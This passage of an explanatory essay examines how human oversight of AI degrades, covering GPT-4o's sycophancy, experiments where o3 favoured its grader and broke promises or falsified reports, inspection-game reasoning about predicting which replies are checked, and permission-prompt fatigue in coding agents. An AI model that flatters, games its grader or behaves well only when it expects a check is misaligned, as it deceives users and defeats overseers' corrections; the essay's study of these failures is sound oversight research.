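OpenAI's explanation changed as it investigated. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, quotes its 29 April statement, which blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. Three days later, OpenAI described several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including the use of users' ratings, new ways of using memory and fresher data. It thought the ratings had likely amplified the shift towards flattery. Because other changes were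 also involved, we can't tell from this episode how much harm the ratings would have done alone.

It does show how several favourable checks can miss the same fault. OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, as did the user trial, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. The company has since promised to block launches based on evidence such as its expert testers' doubts, even when user trials go well.

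After monitoring the launched model for two days, OpenAI could see, partly from user feedback, that it was not behaving as intended. Users' reactions could still reveal the problem even though the trial results had been favorable.

### Models that reason about their grader

GPT-4o could have learned to flatter without representing anyone's approval. A more capable model may work out in each case what its grader, the process that scores its outputs, is likely to reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking, which is scoring well through actions the designers did not intend. If a model notices a way to cheat but does the task properly because it predicts that the grader would catch the cheating, it is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. Its good behaviour depends on it expecting a competent grader.

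Such a model is hard to recognise, because it behaves exactly like one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what they intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model. They trained one on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

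gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when users prefer f

A model that favours neither the grader nor the users has a gap of about zero, and a positive gap means that it favours the grader. The documents have to describe the grader and the users as wanting different things, because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might infer that users share it and adopt the style to please them.

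The researchers could have put the grader's preference in the prompt instead, but a capable model might recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

They applied the method to four stages of a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, whether the opposing preference belonged to users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Its choices between those other authorities changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but smaller and less certain on the other two.

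They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. Changing the model's belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and about 68 late in training. Before reading any documents, the late model broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded completion. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, showed the same pattern.

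To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please. But on three of four evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's leaning. A single positive gap is therefore weaker evidence than a gap that grows during training, especially when the gaps between other authorities barely change.

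The grader in the documents was an automated program that scores code. The results therefore show that a model can come to favour its grader over people, but they don't directly measure how it would treat a human reviewer. The models tested were also intermediate versions of o3 without safety training, not the version OpenAI released.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind, and one attempt by one person can't settle the matter. But the result is evidence against assuming that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

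### Why varied training may favour approval-seeking

A trait can spread in training even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In a simple form that ignores other sources of change, it is

change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward

Suppose half the assistant's replies open with a compliment, and patients approve 90% of these and 70% of the rest. The covariance between opening with a compliment and winning approval is 0.05, and the average approval is 0.8. If each kind of reply becomes more common in proportion to its approval rate, the share with compliments rises by 6.25 points (0.05/0.8) in one round. After ten rounds it exceeds 92%, without any rule about compliments.

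*Trait Hitchhiking* tests the equation on a toy learner that chooses from a fixed set of actions. Reward depended only on the quality of an action. A separate trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively, and the equation closely matched these changes. A trait could not spread if none of the available actions displayed it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, gives a more general account of which training pressures make traits more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

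Training on more kinds of task can favour a general habit of working out what the grader rewards over skills that help with only one kind. As a rough calculation, suppose training lasts 200 rounds and a habit's odds are multiplied by 1.05 in each round where it helps. If ten kinds of task share the rounds equally, a skill that helps with only one kind gets 20 rounds, and its odds rise 2.7-fold. The general habit could help in all 200, and its odds would rise about 17,000-fold. With only two kinds of task, the specialised skill would get 100 rounds and its odds would rise about 130-fold, so the general habit would have a much smaller advantage.

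In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can also come to dominate from a very rare start if the training is varied enough. For each tenfold fall in the initial frequency of reward-seeking, the variety required grows by a roughly constant factor.

But working out what the user wants also helps across many tasks. As long as the grader and the user agree, varied training gives reward-seeking no advantage over working out what the user wants, unless reward-seeking is easier to learn or more common to begin with. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when the grader rewards something the user would reject. Correcting the grader's mistakes would reduce that advantage but would not remove reward-seeking that had already developed. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly gets full reward, so training cannot penalise it.

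### The same skill in a good assistant

An assistant that serves people well also has to predict their judgments. The clinic's assistant should know when a patient will find a reply rude, or will misunderstand it and take the wrong dose. The models that Wen and colleagues rewarded only for correctness lacked part of this skill, and their explanations failed to convince people of correct answers. A high approval rate is also not suspicious in itself. If the assistant has learned what patients need, the receptionist should approve nearly everything, and each approval should carry little information.

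One kind of assistant tries to satisfy the judgment the receptionist will make with the time and information she has, while the other tries to satisfy the judgment she would make if she knew everything relevant that the assistant knows. These judgments are the same for appointment times, which she can check, but not for medicines, which she can't.

Approval rates cannot distinguish better replies from more convincing ones. Suppose the receptionist's approval of replies to harder messages rises from 64% to 90%. All the replies may now be good, with her still approving 90% of good ones. Or 40% may still be bad, but convincing enough that she now approves 90% of those too. She would then be approving 36 bad replies in every 100 written, compared with 10 before, and a pharmacist who thoroughly checked 20 approved replies would almost certainly find a bad one.

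The number of bad replies the overseer approves is more revealing than the share of bad replies she approves. The share rises even when an assistant learns honestly from her corrections, because the errors she can catch disappear first. If the assistant only replaces those errors with good replies, the number she misses stays the same. If that number grows, training is producing more of the errors she can't see. This increase would show that her approval had become a worse target, but not whether the assistant was reasoning about her.

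To find out whether an assistant aims at approval or at people's welfare, a developer has to change what the overseer can see or reward while keeping what people need the same. Suppose the receptionist gains access to patients' medicine lists, and the assistant knows which replies she will review. An assistant that aims at her approval would take more care over medicines only in those replies, while one that aims at patients' welfare has no reason to treat reviewed and unreviewed replies differently. The o3 experiment used the same logic but varied the model's beliefs instead of the reviewer's powers.

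A good test result is weak evidence if the model recognises the test, and training against a bad result may only teach the model what graders check. This is one reason to examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. In a shorter account of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. They note that this does not directly measure reward-seeking, since a model can represent its grader and still do what the user asked.

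## Do people keep checking a system that is usually right?

Checking takes the overseer's time whether or not it reveals a mistake. As the system improves, the overseer finds fewer mistakes with the same effort, and at some point even a conscientious person has reason to skim.

### When a check is worth making

A check pays for itself if

error rate × chance of detection × harm avoided > cost of the check

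At the assistant's original error rate of 5%, the careful receptionist's check was worth 0.3 points per reply (0.05 × 0.6 × 10). If reading a reply takes time worth 0.1 points, checking is worthwhile. With the same skill and reading time, it stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below about 1.7%. At 1%, the clinic does better to skip the check and accept the occasional loss.

The formula ignores the good replies she stops by mistake, which reduce the value of a check. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins discusses recruiters who would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all of an AI system's recommendations. He would take them off the task rather than try to make them pay attention. On that view, some loss of interest in checking is the correct response to a good system.

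But the person who checks and the people who benefit are often different. The receptionist spends the time, and the patients suffer the harm. Her employer therefore has to give her a reason to look, and this gets harder as the assistant improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a worker who can submit an AI system's answer unread or put in effort e, between 0 and 1, to find its errors. The employer sees only whether the final answer is right. Suppose the worker catches an error with probability e, her effort costs her e²/2, and she earns R for each correct answer. If the AI system errs with probability p, her best choice is

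e = R × p

The employer must pay the worker 5 per correct answer to get half of full effort when the system errs 10% of the time, and 500 when it errs 0.1% of the time. That effort costs the worker 0.125. Nearly all of the 500 pays for answers that would have been right anyway.

Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p under any scheme that is linear in the number of correct answers. For more elaborate schemes based on accuracy, they prove a weaker bound, in which pay still grows without limit but perhaps only as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. At that rate, pay would triple as the error rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, instead of rising a hundredfold. Their model also rules out negative payments. An employer who could fine the worker 500 for each error she let through would get the same effort without the very high pay, but few people would accept those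 terms.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, who described an earlier version of the problem, call it the human–AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they conclude that a rational company might rely on the AI system alone and accept its failures, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. *When Thinking Pays Off*, by Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), also treats over-reliance as a problem of incentives. They note that people too often follow AI advice even when their own judgment would have been better.

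### The inspection game

The discussion so far assumes a fixed error rate. But if the system behaves differently when it expects a check, each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Game theorists call this the inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a version in which a citizen gains g from an offence but incurs a penalty p if an inspector checks. The inspector loses k by checking and gains r for catching an offence. The penalty exceeds the citizen's gain (p > g), and the reward for catching an offence exceeds the loss from checking (r > k).

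If nobody offends, looking is a waste of k, so inspectors stop. Offending then pays. When offences become common, looking pays again, and offending no longer does. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides act at random:

rate of offences = k/r

rate of inspections = g/p

Suppose the clinic's assistant can skip looking up a patient's medicine list. It gains 1 point of training reward for skipping but loses 4 if the receptionist checks that reply. Each check takes 1 unit of her effort, and catching a skipped lookup is worth 20 units to her. In equilibrium, the assistant skips 5% of lookups and she checks 25% of its replies. If the clinic raises the penalty from 4 to 10, she checks only 10% of replies, but the assistant still skips 5% of lookups, because at that rate the expected benefit of a check equals the effort it takes. Making checks easier does reduce skipping, and if each check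 takes 0.2 units of effort, the rate falls to 1%.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI training, where one model solves problems and another audits it. The paper uses "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Heavier penalties deter the solver but weaken the auditor's reason to audit. Good behaviour without audits is an equilibrium only if the solver gains nothing by misbehaving. The temptation therefore returns for a learner that behaves well only because it expects a check, as the reward-seeking versions of o3 might, but not for one that would look up the medicine list anyway. The receptionist can't tell which kind she has from a long record of good replies.

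Inspecting a quarter of the replies deters the assistant only if it can't predict which quarter she will inspect. If it has learned that she reads only the replies that name a drug, it can skip the lookup in all the others without ever being penalized.

Because the game has no stable resting point, Agarwal and colleagues let a controller adjust both models' rewards during training. On programming tasks, this reduced false or unfounded answers by up to 52% compared with their best baselines. The experiment shows that the incentives can be managed when both players are language models that change gradually under training, but managing a person who is bored with checking is a quite different problem.

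Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated populations in which people copy whoever is doing better. In an infinitely large population, offences and inspections rise and fall in cycles. With a few inspectors and many citizens, the outcome depended on the initial rate of offending. If that rate was below k/r, inspection died out and everyone eventually offended, so offending was more dangerous in the long run when it started out rare than when it started out common. The simulated inspectors could only copy one another, so inspection could not return once they had all stopped, but real overseers can start checking again after an accident.

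Less checking does not always invite abuse. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), simulated players meet repeatedly, so they have something to lose by cheating, and they can save effort by not monitoring their partner every round. Trusting strategies, which skip some of this monitoring, spread in many of the games and increased cooperation, most strongly where the temptation to cheat was large.

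### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Coding agents offer the best data on what people do, because they often prompt users for permission. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users rejected only 3% of its permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

The gap between prompts and plans is suggestive, but it doesn't measure vigilance. People can reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way. They also care more about plans. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products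 show a raw command on a single line, which gives the reviewer less information than a plan or a display of edits.

A 97% approval rate could reflect careful checking or habit. To find out which, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, which also reads the user's instructions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

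The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the check allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the check alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check caught and 5% of those it missed, so their few catches were mostly redundant.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's refusal rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them fastest from the start.

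### What an approval proves

Suppose 1 in 1,000 permission requests is dangerous. Reviewers approve about 97% of harmless requests and, going by the testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio then barely differs from 1, and after an approval the chance of danger is

0.001 × 0.864 / 0.97 ≈ 0.0009

or about 0.9 in 1,000. After the automated check, which let 11% of the dangerous commands through, it would be about 0.11 in 1,000. A refusal by a person says little more than an approval, since it raises the chance of danger only to about 1 in 220. Most refusals must have other causes.

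If dangers occur at this rate, a ten-second check that catches 13.6% of them saves more time than it takes only if each danger would destroy more than 20 hours of work. At a detection rate of 5%, the threshold is about 56 hours. Losing a production database would easily destroy more work than that, so the prompts may have been worth answering even at this level of attention. They were not worth answering for a scratch file that the user can restore in a minute.

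These calculations combine rates from two different populations. The 97% comes from customers working on their own code, and the 13.6% comes from hired testers in a practice environment where they had nothing to lose. Customers might catch more because they know what their project should be doing, or less because they are busier. The 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption.

Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default. In an earlier Anthropic test the check did less well, missing 17% of 52 risky actions from employees' sessions. At the time, Anthropic wrote that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that people cannot keep approving actions safely, but he pointed to the 11% that still gets through and asked for more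 independent confirmation.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the planted-command test because users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the sessions.

An independent experiment found that people performed much better under different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to decide whether to allow each action blocked 59.6% of these seven. The actions were described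 in plain language, 39% of them were overreach, and the session was short, so nobody had time to learn to expect that nearly every action would be fine. The roughly 40% of overreaching actions that people allowed weren't all lapses, since 30 of 34 people were happy for the assistant to call the airport without being asked.

Yan's results also count against a simple fatigue explanation, in which fewer prompts would lead to closer attention. Another group set rules in advance and then answered an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. When asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the rule-setters saw only the kinds of prompts they had asked to see, but they were more lenient on all seven actions.

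### Rare targets

People miss rare things even when they are trying hard to find them. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reviews later work that found the same effect in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards.

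A searcher may miss more targets because she has become worse at telling them from everything else, or because she now demands more evidence before saying "yes". Suppose dangerous commands look more suspicious than harmless ones by 2.5 standard deviations on average. A reviewer who sets her threshold halfway between the two averages misses 11% of the dangerous commands and raises false alarms on 11% of the harmless ones. If she raises the threshold by three quarters of a standard deviation, she can still tell the two kinds apart as well as before, but she misses 31% of the dangerous commands and her false alarms fall to 2%.

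In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people's threshold for reporting a target shifts when targets are rare. The average shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, while the change in people's ability to tell targets from non-targets was too small to distinguish from zero. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that the true average is lower. Few experiments used targets as rare as those in real screening.

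Raising the threshold is partly rational. If 1% of commands are dangerous and the reviewer considers a miss no worse than a false alarm, her best threshold in the example is so high that she misses 72% of the dangerous ones. She should keep the threshold halfway only if a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss that deletes a database may well be that bad, but a false alarm interrupts her work immediately, while she may never find out about a miss.

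Immediate feedback made the shift larger. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, and each confirmation strengthens people's expectation of finding nothing next time. Users of coding agents have a similar experience all day when they approve a command and see that the program still runs.

Caruso and colleagues also describe an opposite effect. When people sort items one at a time without feedback and one category becomes rarer, they tend to widen that category to include milder cases. This might have contributed to the rise in "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena while the models improved, though the voting records can't show whether it did. So overseers could become stricter if they never learn the outcomes, even though constant visible success would make them laxer. In visual search, however, withholding feedback weakened the usual effect but didn't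 reliably reverse it.

A changed threshold may not be the whole explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked 60 people's attention while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Anthropic did not report how often its testers refused harmless commands, so the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect either a higher threshold or less reading. An employer's bonus for catching errors might lower the threshold, but it has less effect on someone whose mind has wandered. Its effect on the threshold is also limited. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding people more for rare targets helped them find those targets, but rarity still had the stronger influence.

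Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of automation research similarly found that people monitor a reliable automated system poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, which is called automation complacency. It affected experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it. A programmer who answers permission prompts while working on something else is in the same position. Reading a command is a different skill from watching a cockpit display or searching an X-ray, so these studies make Anthropic's result plausible but can't be used to predict its size.

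### Where experienced users look

People may also check less because they have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic's study of February 2026 followed how Claude Code users changed with experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But interruptions became more frequent too, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the next.)

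Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners inspect each step, while experienced users watch the whole and step in when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible way to check, since a person who lets routine steps pass can spend more time on the few that might do damage. But a user who approves every command can object at the prompt and has no need to interrupt, so turning the prompts off will produce interruptions even if her attention stays the same or declines somewhat. Users also often interrupt for reasons unrelated to danger, such as the agent being slow. And users who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the product enough to stay, so they may differ from beginners in more than experience.

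Other figures from the same study less clearly show people shifting their attention to the actions that matter most. On Anthropic's programming interface, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. They were not concentrating their involvement on the hardest work, although the hardest tasks aren't necessarily the riskiest, and approving every step of a long task is impractical. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, so staff may have intervened less simply because there were fewer problems.

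Software practitioners report both becoming less careful over time and checking risky requests more closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. Yet 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. In the wider survey, 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents while they were running. These figures are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that they understate the decline in care.

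If the accounts are roughly right, the overall approval rate exaggerates the problem, because people save their attention for requests that look risky. But this helps only if the dangerous requests are among those that look risky. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt lacked information they needed. One such prompt was a request to run a script called setup.py. It looks like routine installation, but approving it also approves any code inside the script, including code that deletes files.

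## How can corrections be kept meaningful?

Feedback loses value for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Paying closer attention won't help a receptionist notice a fault that only a pharmacist would recognise. When labels are redundant, the developer can ask for labels on different cases, although algorithms that choose the cases have a mixed record. The table lists the harder problems.

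| Problem | Possible remedies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The learner makes errors with high confidence | Random audits | Hundreds or thousands of careful judgments |
| The overseer has stopped looking | Planted test cases; fewer but larger decisions | Time spent on fake problems; less control over each step |
| The overseer can't see the fault | Real outcomes, more time, better tools, AI-written critiques | Delay; reviewers who copy the assistant |
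| Training has optimised for approval | Evaluators kept out of training; decoupled feedback | Judgments that don't improve the learner; more training data |
| The learner is too certain to change or defer | Discounting old labels; room in the model for the unknown; deference as a separate commitment | Lost lessons; more questions |

### Random audits

In a random audit, people check cases drawn by chance, regardless of the learner's confidence in them. People who see only low-confidence cases can't tell how often the learner is wrong about the rest.

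Suppose a share e of the assistant's replies are bad. The chance that n randomly chosen replies are all good is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 audits find nothing wrong, the clinic can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of replies are bad. If one of the 300 replies is bad, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean audits. A company with millions of users needs no more audits than the clinic for the same bound, because the formula doesn't depend on how many replies the assistant writes.

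The bound applies to the average over all replies, so it can hide a high error rate on a dangerous topic. If 5% of replies concern painkillers and a fifth of those are bad, the overall error rate could still be only 1%. A clinic concerned about painkillers should audit a separate sample of those replies. The bound also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad reply. If she recognises 60% of them, 300 clean audits give a bound of about 1.7%. The pharmacist should do the auditing, because the receptionist can't see any of the faults that training has left in the assistant's replies and would find nothing wrong even in 3,000 of them. Each new version of the assistant also needs new audits. A company that ships a version every five hours would need 1,440 audits a day to keep a 1% bound on each.

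In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano bases a system of supervision on random audits. Whenever the system needs a human judgment, it flips a coin that comes up heads perhaps 0.001% of the time. On heads, a person receives the context and gives a judgment. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and uses the prediction as if the person had said it.

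Christiano's proposal suits a learner that predicts its overseer well and so has almost no incentive to defer (Δ). The learner acts without waiting for verdicts, but the overseer still judges a few cases to keep testing its predictions. Since these verdicts can come later, the overseer can spend hours on a case or see how it turned out. If people judged 0.001% of cases, Cursor's Tab, which handles 400 million requests a day, would need about 4,000 judgments a day. At that rate, a clinic that sends 50,000 replies would probably get no judgments, and it would need a rate of 0.6% to get 300.

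In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains why the choice of which cases to audit must be unpredictable and made after the learner has acted. The learner then can't treat audited cases differently from the others, so if it behaves well on the audited ones, it should behave well on the rest. Auditing also deals with ageing data, because it continues while the system is in use. Christiano doubts that researchers will ever need cryptographic random numbers for this, but wants to know that a robust version exists for very capable learners.

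Christiano gives two reasons why the rate of real judgments can't fall to zero. People forget how to judge if they never do it, and the predictor needs some examples, though fewer as it learns to use other information about the overseer. He also acknowledges that every kind of oversight requires the system to cooperate. Even a perfect prediction reproduces the overseer's mistakes. An audit after the event can't prevent the harm it finds, so his scheme is a poor fit for irreversible actions.

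Rare audits can deter a learner that behaves well only when it expects a check, but only if the penalty is large. By the logic of the inspection game, auditing 0.6% of replies removes the incentive to skip a lookup only if the penalty is at least 167 times the gain from skipping it.

### Finding out who is looking

Planted cases can show how often an overseer approves something bad, which an approval rate can't. If the clinic's manager slips ten bad replies into the queue, and the careful receptionist catches 60% of that kind, the receptionist will approve about four. Her careless colleague will approve nearly all of them. Ten cases are usually enough to tell these two apart, but smaller differences take many more. A reviewer who catches 80% of faults could easily score anywhere from 62% to 98% on 20 planted cases. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*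 therefore recommends pooling results over many cases drawn from a large, representative library.

That study concerns airport security, where planted cases are routine. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns immediately that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threats. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they resume work if they fall below a minimum score.

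Planted cases can also improve attention. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this in four experiments with students who searched for rare letters among similar ones. In two experiments, planting extra targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6% and from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no measurable rise in false alarms. The benefit appeared even without feedback on the planted targets, so it seems to come mainly from making targets feel less rare, although feedback helped further.

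The students improved only on the kinds of target the researchers planted. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking suggested they had started looking first at shapes that resembled the planted letter. A clinic that planted only wrong appointment times might therefore draw its receptionist's attention away from wrong doses.

The two experiments also used far more planted cases than most workplaces could tolerate. A quarter of all the images were plants, which doubled the share containing a target from 20% to 40%. If 1 in 1,000 commands is dangerous and a coding tool adds a fake dangerous one every 200 commands, dangerous-looking commands are still only about 6 in 1,000, and nobody has shown that such a small change helps. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over the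 alternative of double screening, in which two people read each scan.

Planted images must also look real, because screeners who learn to spot flaws in them can score well without getting better at finding bombs. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images, and 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. For threats projected onto loose items in a tray, the figure was 65%.

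A developer can also ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. In ten minutes, a reviewer can check 60 commands for ten seconds each or two plans for five minutes each. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is at best a hopeful sign that this works, and the leniency of Yan's rule-setters suggests that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough. Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it, so each action still has to be compared with the plan. Software can do that consistently, however many actions there are.

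### Giving the overseer something new to say

A correction can teach a capable learner something only if the overseer knows something the learner does not. One source of such knowledge is the outcome of earlier advice. If a nurse phones a sample of patients a week after the assistant advised them, she may learn that some misread the dose, which neither the assistant nor the receptionist could have known from the text. But outcomes arrive late, and the clinic sees them only for replies it sent.

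Giving people time and tools also helps keep their corrections meaningful, as it did for the annotators of Skywork-Reward-V2. In a more recent approach, an AI system writes the critique and a person decides what to do with it.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI assistance on court cases in which a creditor sues and the debtor doesn't respond. The court can then rule for the creditor, but somebody should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. With an AI assistant, reviewers' accuracy rose by 6.0%, their time per requirement fell by more than 25%, and they made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt. Their findings became more precise, and there was no evidence that they missed more of what they should have found. So assistance can improve both speed and accuracy, at least when the documents show whether each requirement is met.

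The results are less favourable when errors are harder to define. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking AI agents' work. People given a long record of the agent's steps missed small but important errors. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. This is a problem because overseers who become more confident without becoming more accurate may check less carefully next time.

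Studies of scientific peer review give a better picture of what AI critiques contain. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 comments on 82 papers from Nature journals. AI reviewers produced a higher share of comments that were correct, significant and well supported than each paper's best-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers also raised valid points that people had missed, but they made more factual errors. In a trial at the AI conference AAAI, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), survey respondents rated AI reviews above human ones for finding technical errors, but 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed.

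Using several AI reviewers has limited benefit because they probably miss many of the same errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best model caught 71.6% of the errors that researchers had planted in papers, and all the models together caught 83.3%. If a second model had caught half the errors independently of the best one, those two alone would have caught about 86%. The scientists who graded the Nature reviews also found that AI reviewers repeated one another far more than people did.

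Human reviewers can also lose their independence if they all read the same critique. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who read the same AI-written critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With four people and one paper, the closer agreement could be chance, or the critique may have settled some factual questions. But anchoring on the critique would also produce this pattern, and the study warns of that risk. If the errors of four such reviewers had a correlation of 0.8, the four would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent reviewers.

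None of these studies establishes how often people merely follow the assistant. Researchers could test this directly by planting faults in the critiques, such as omitting a serious error or inventing one, and counting how often reviewers notice. Until someone runs that test at scale, it is safer for reviewers to write down their own judgment before reading the critique. Suppose the pharmacist catches 60% of bad replies alone and the assistant's critique catches 80%. If she simply adopts the critique, the clinic catches 80%. If she judges first and then combines her objections with the critique's, the clinic catches 92%, provided their misses are independent. However, she has to read every reply in full, so the clinic loses the time savings.

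### Judgments that training never touches

Once a model has been trained to win one judge's approval, the developer needs to evaluate it with other judges whose verdicts are never used to train it. OpenAI did not separate training from evaluation in this way when it tested its flattering GPT-4o update.

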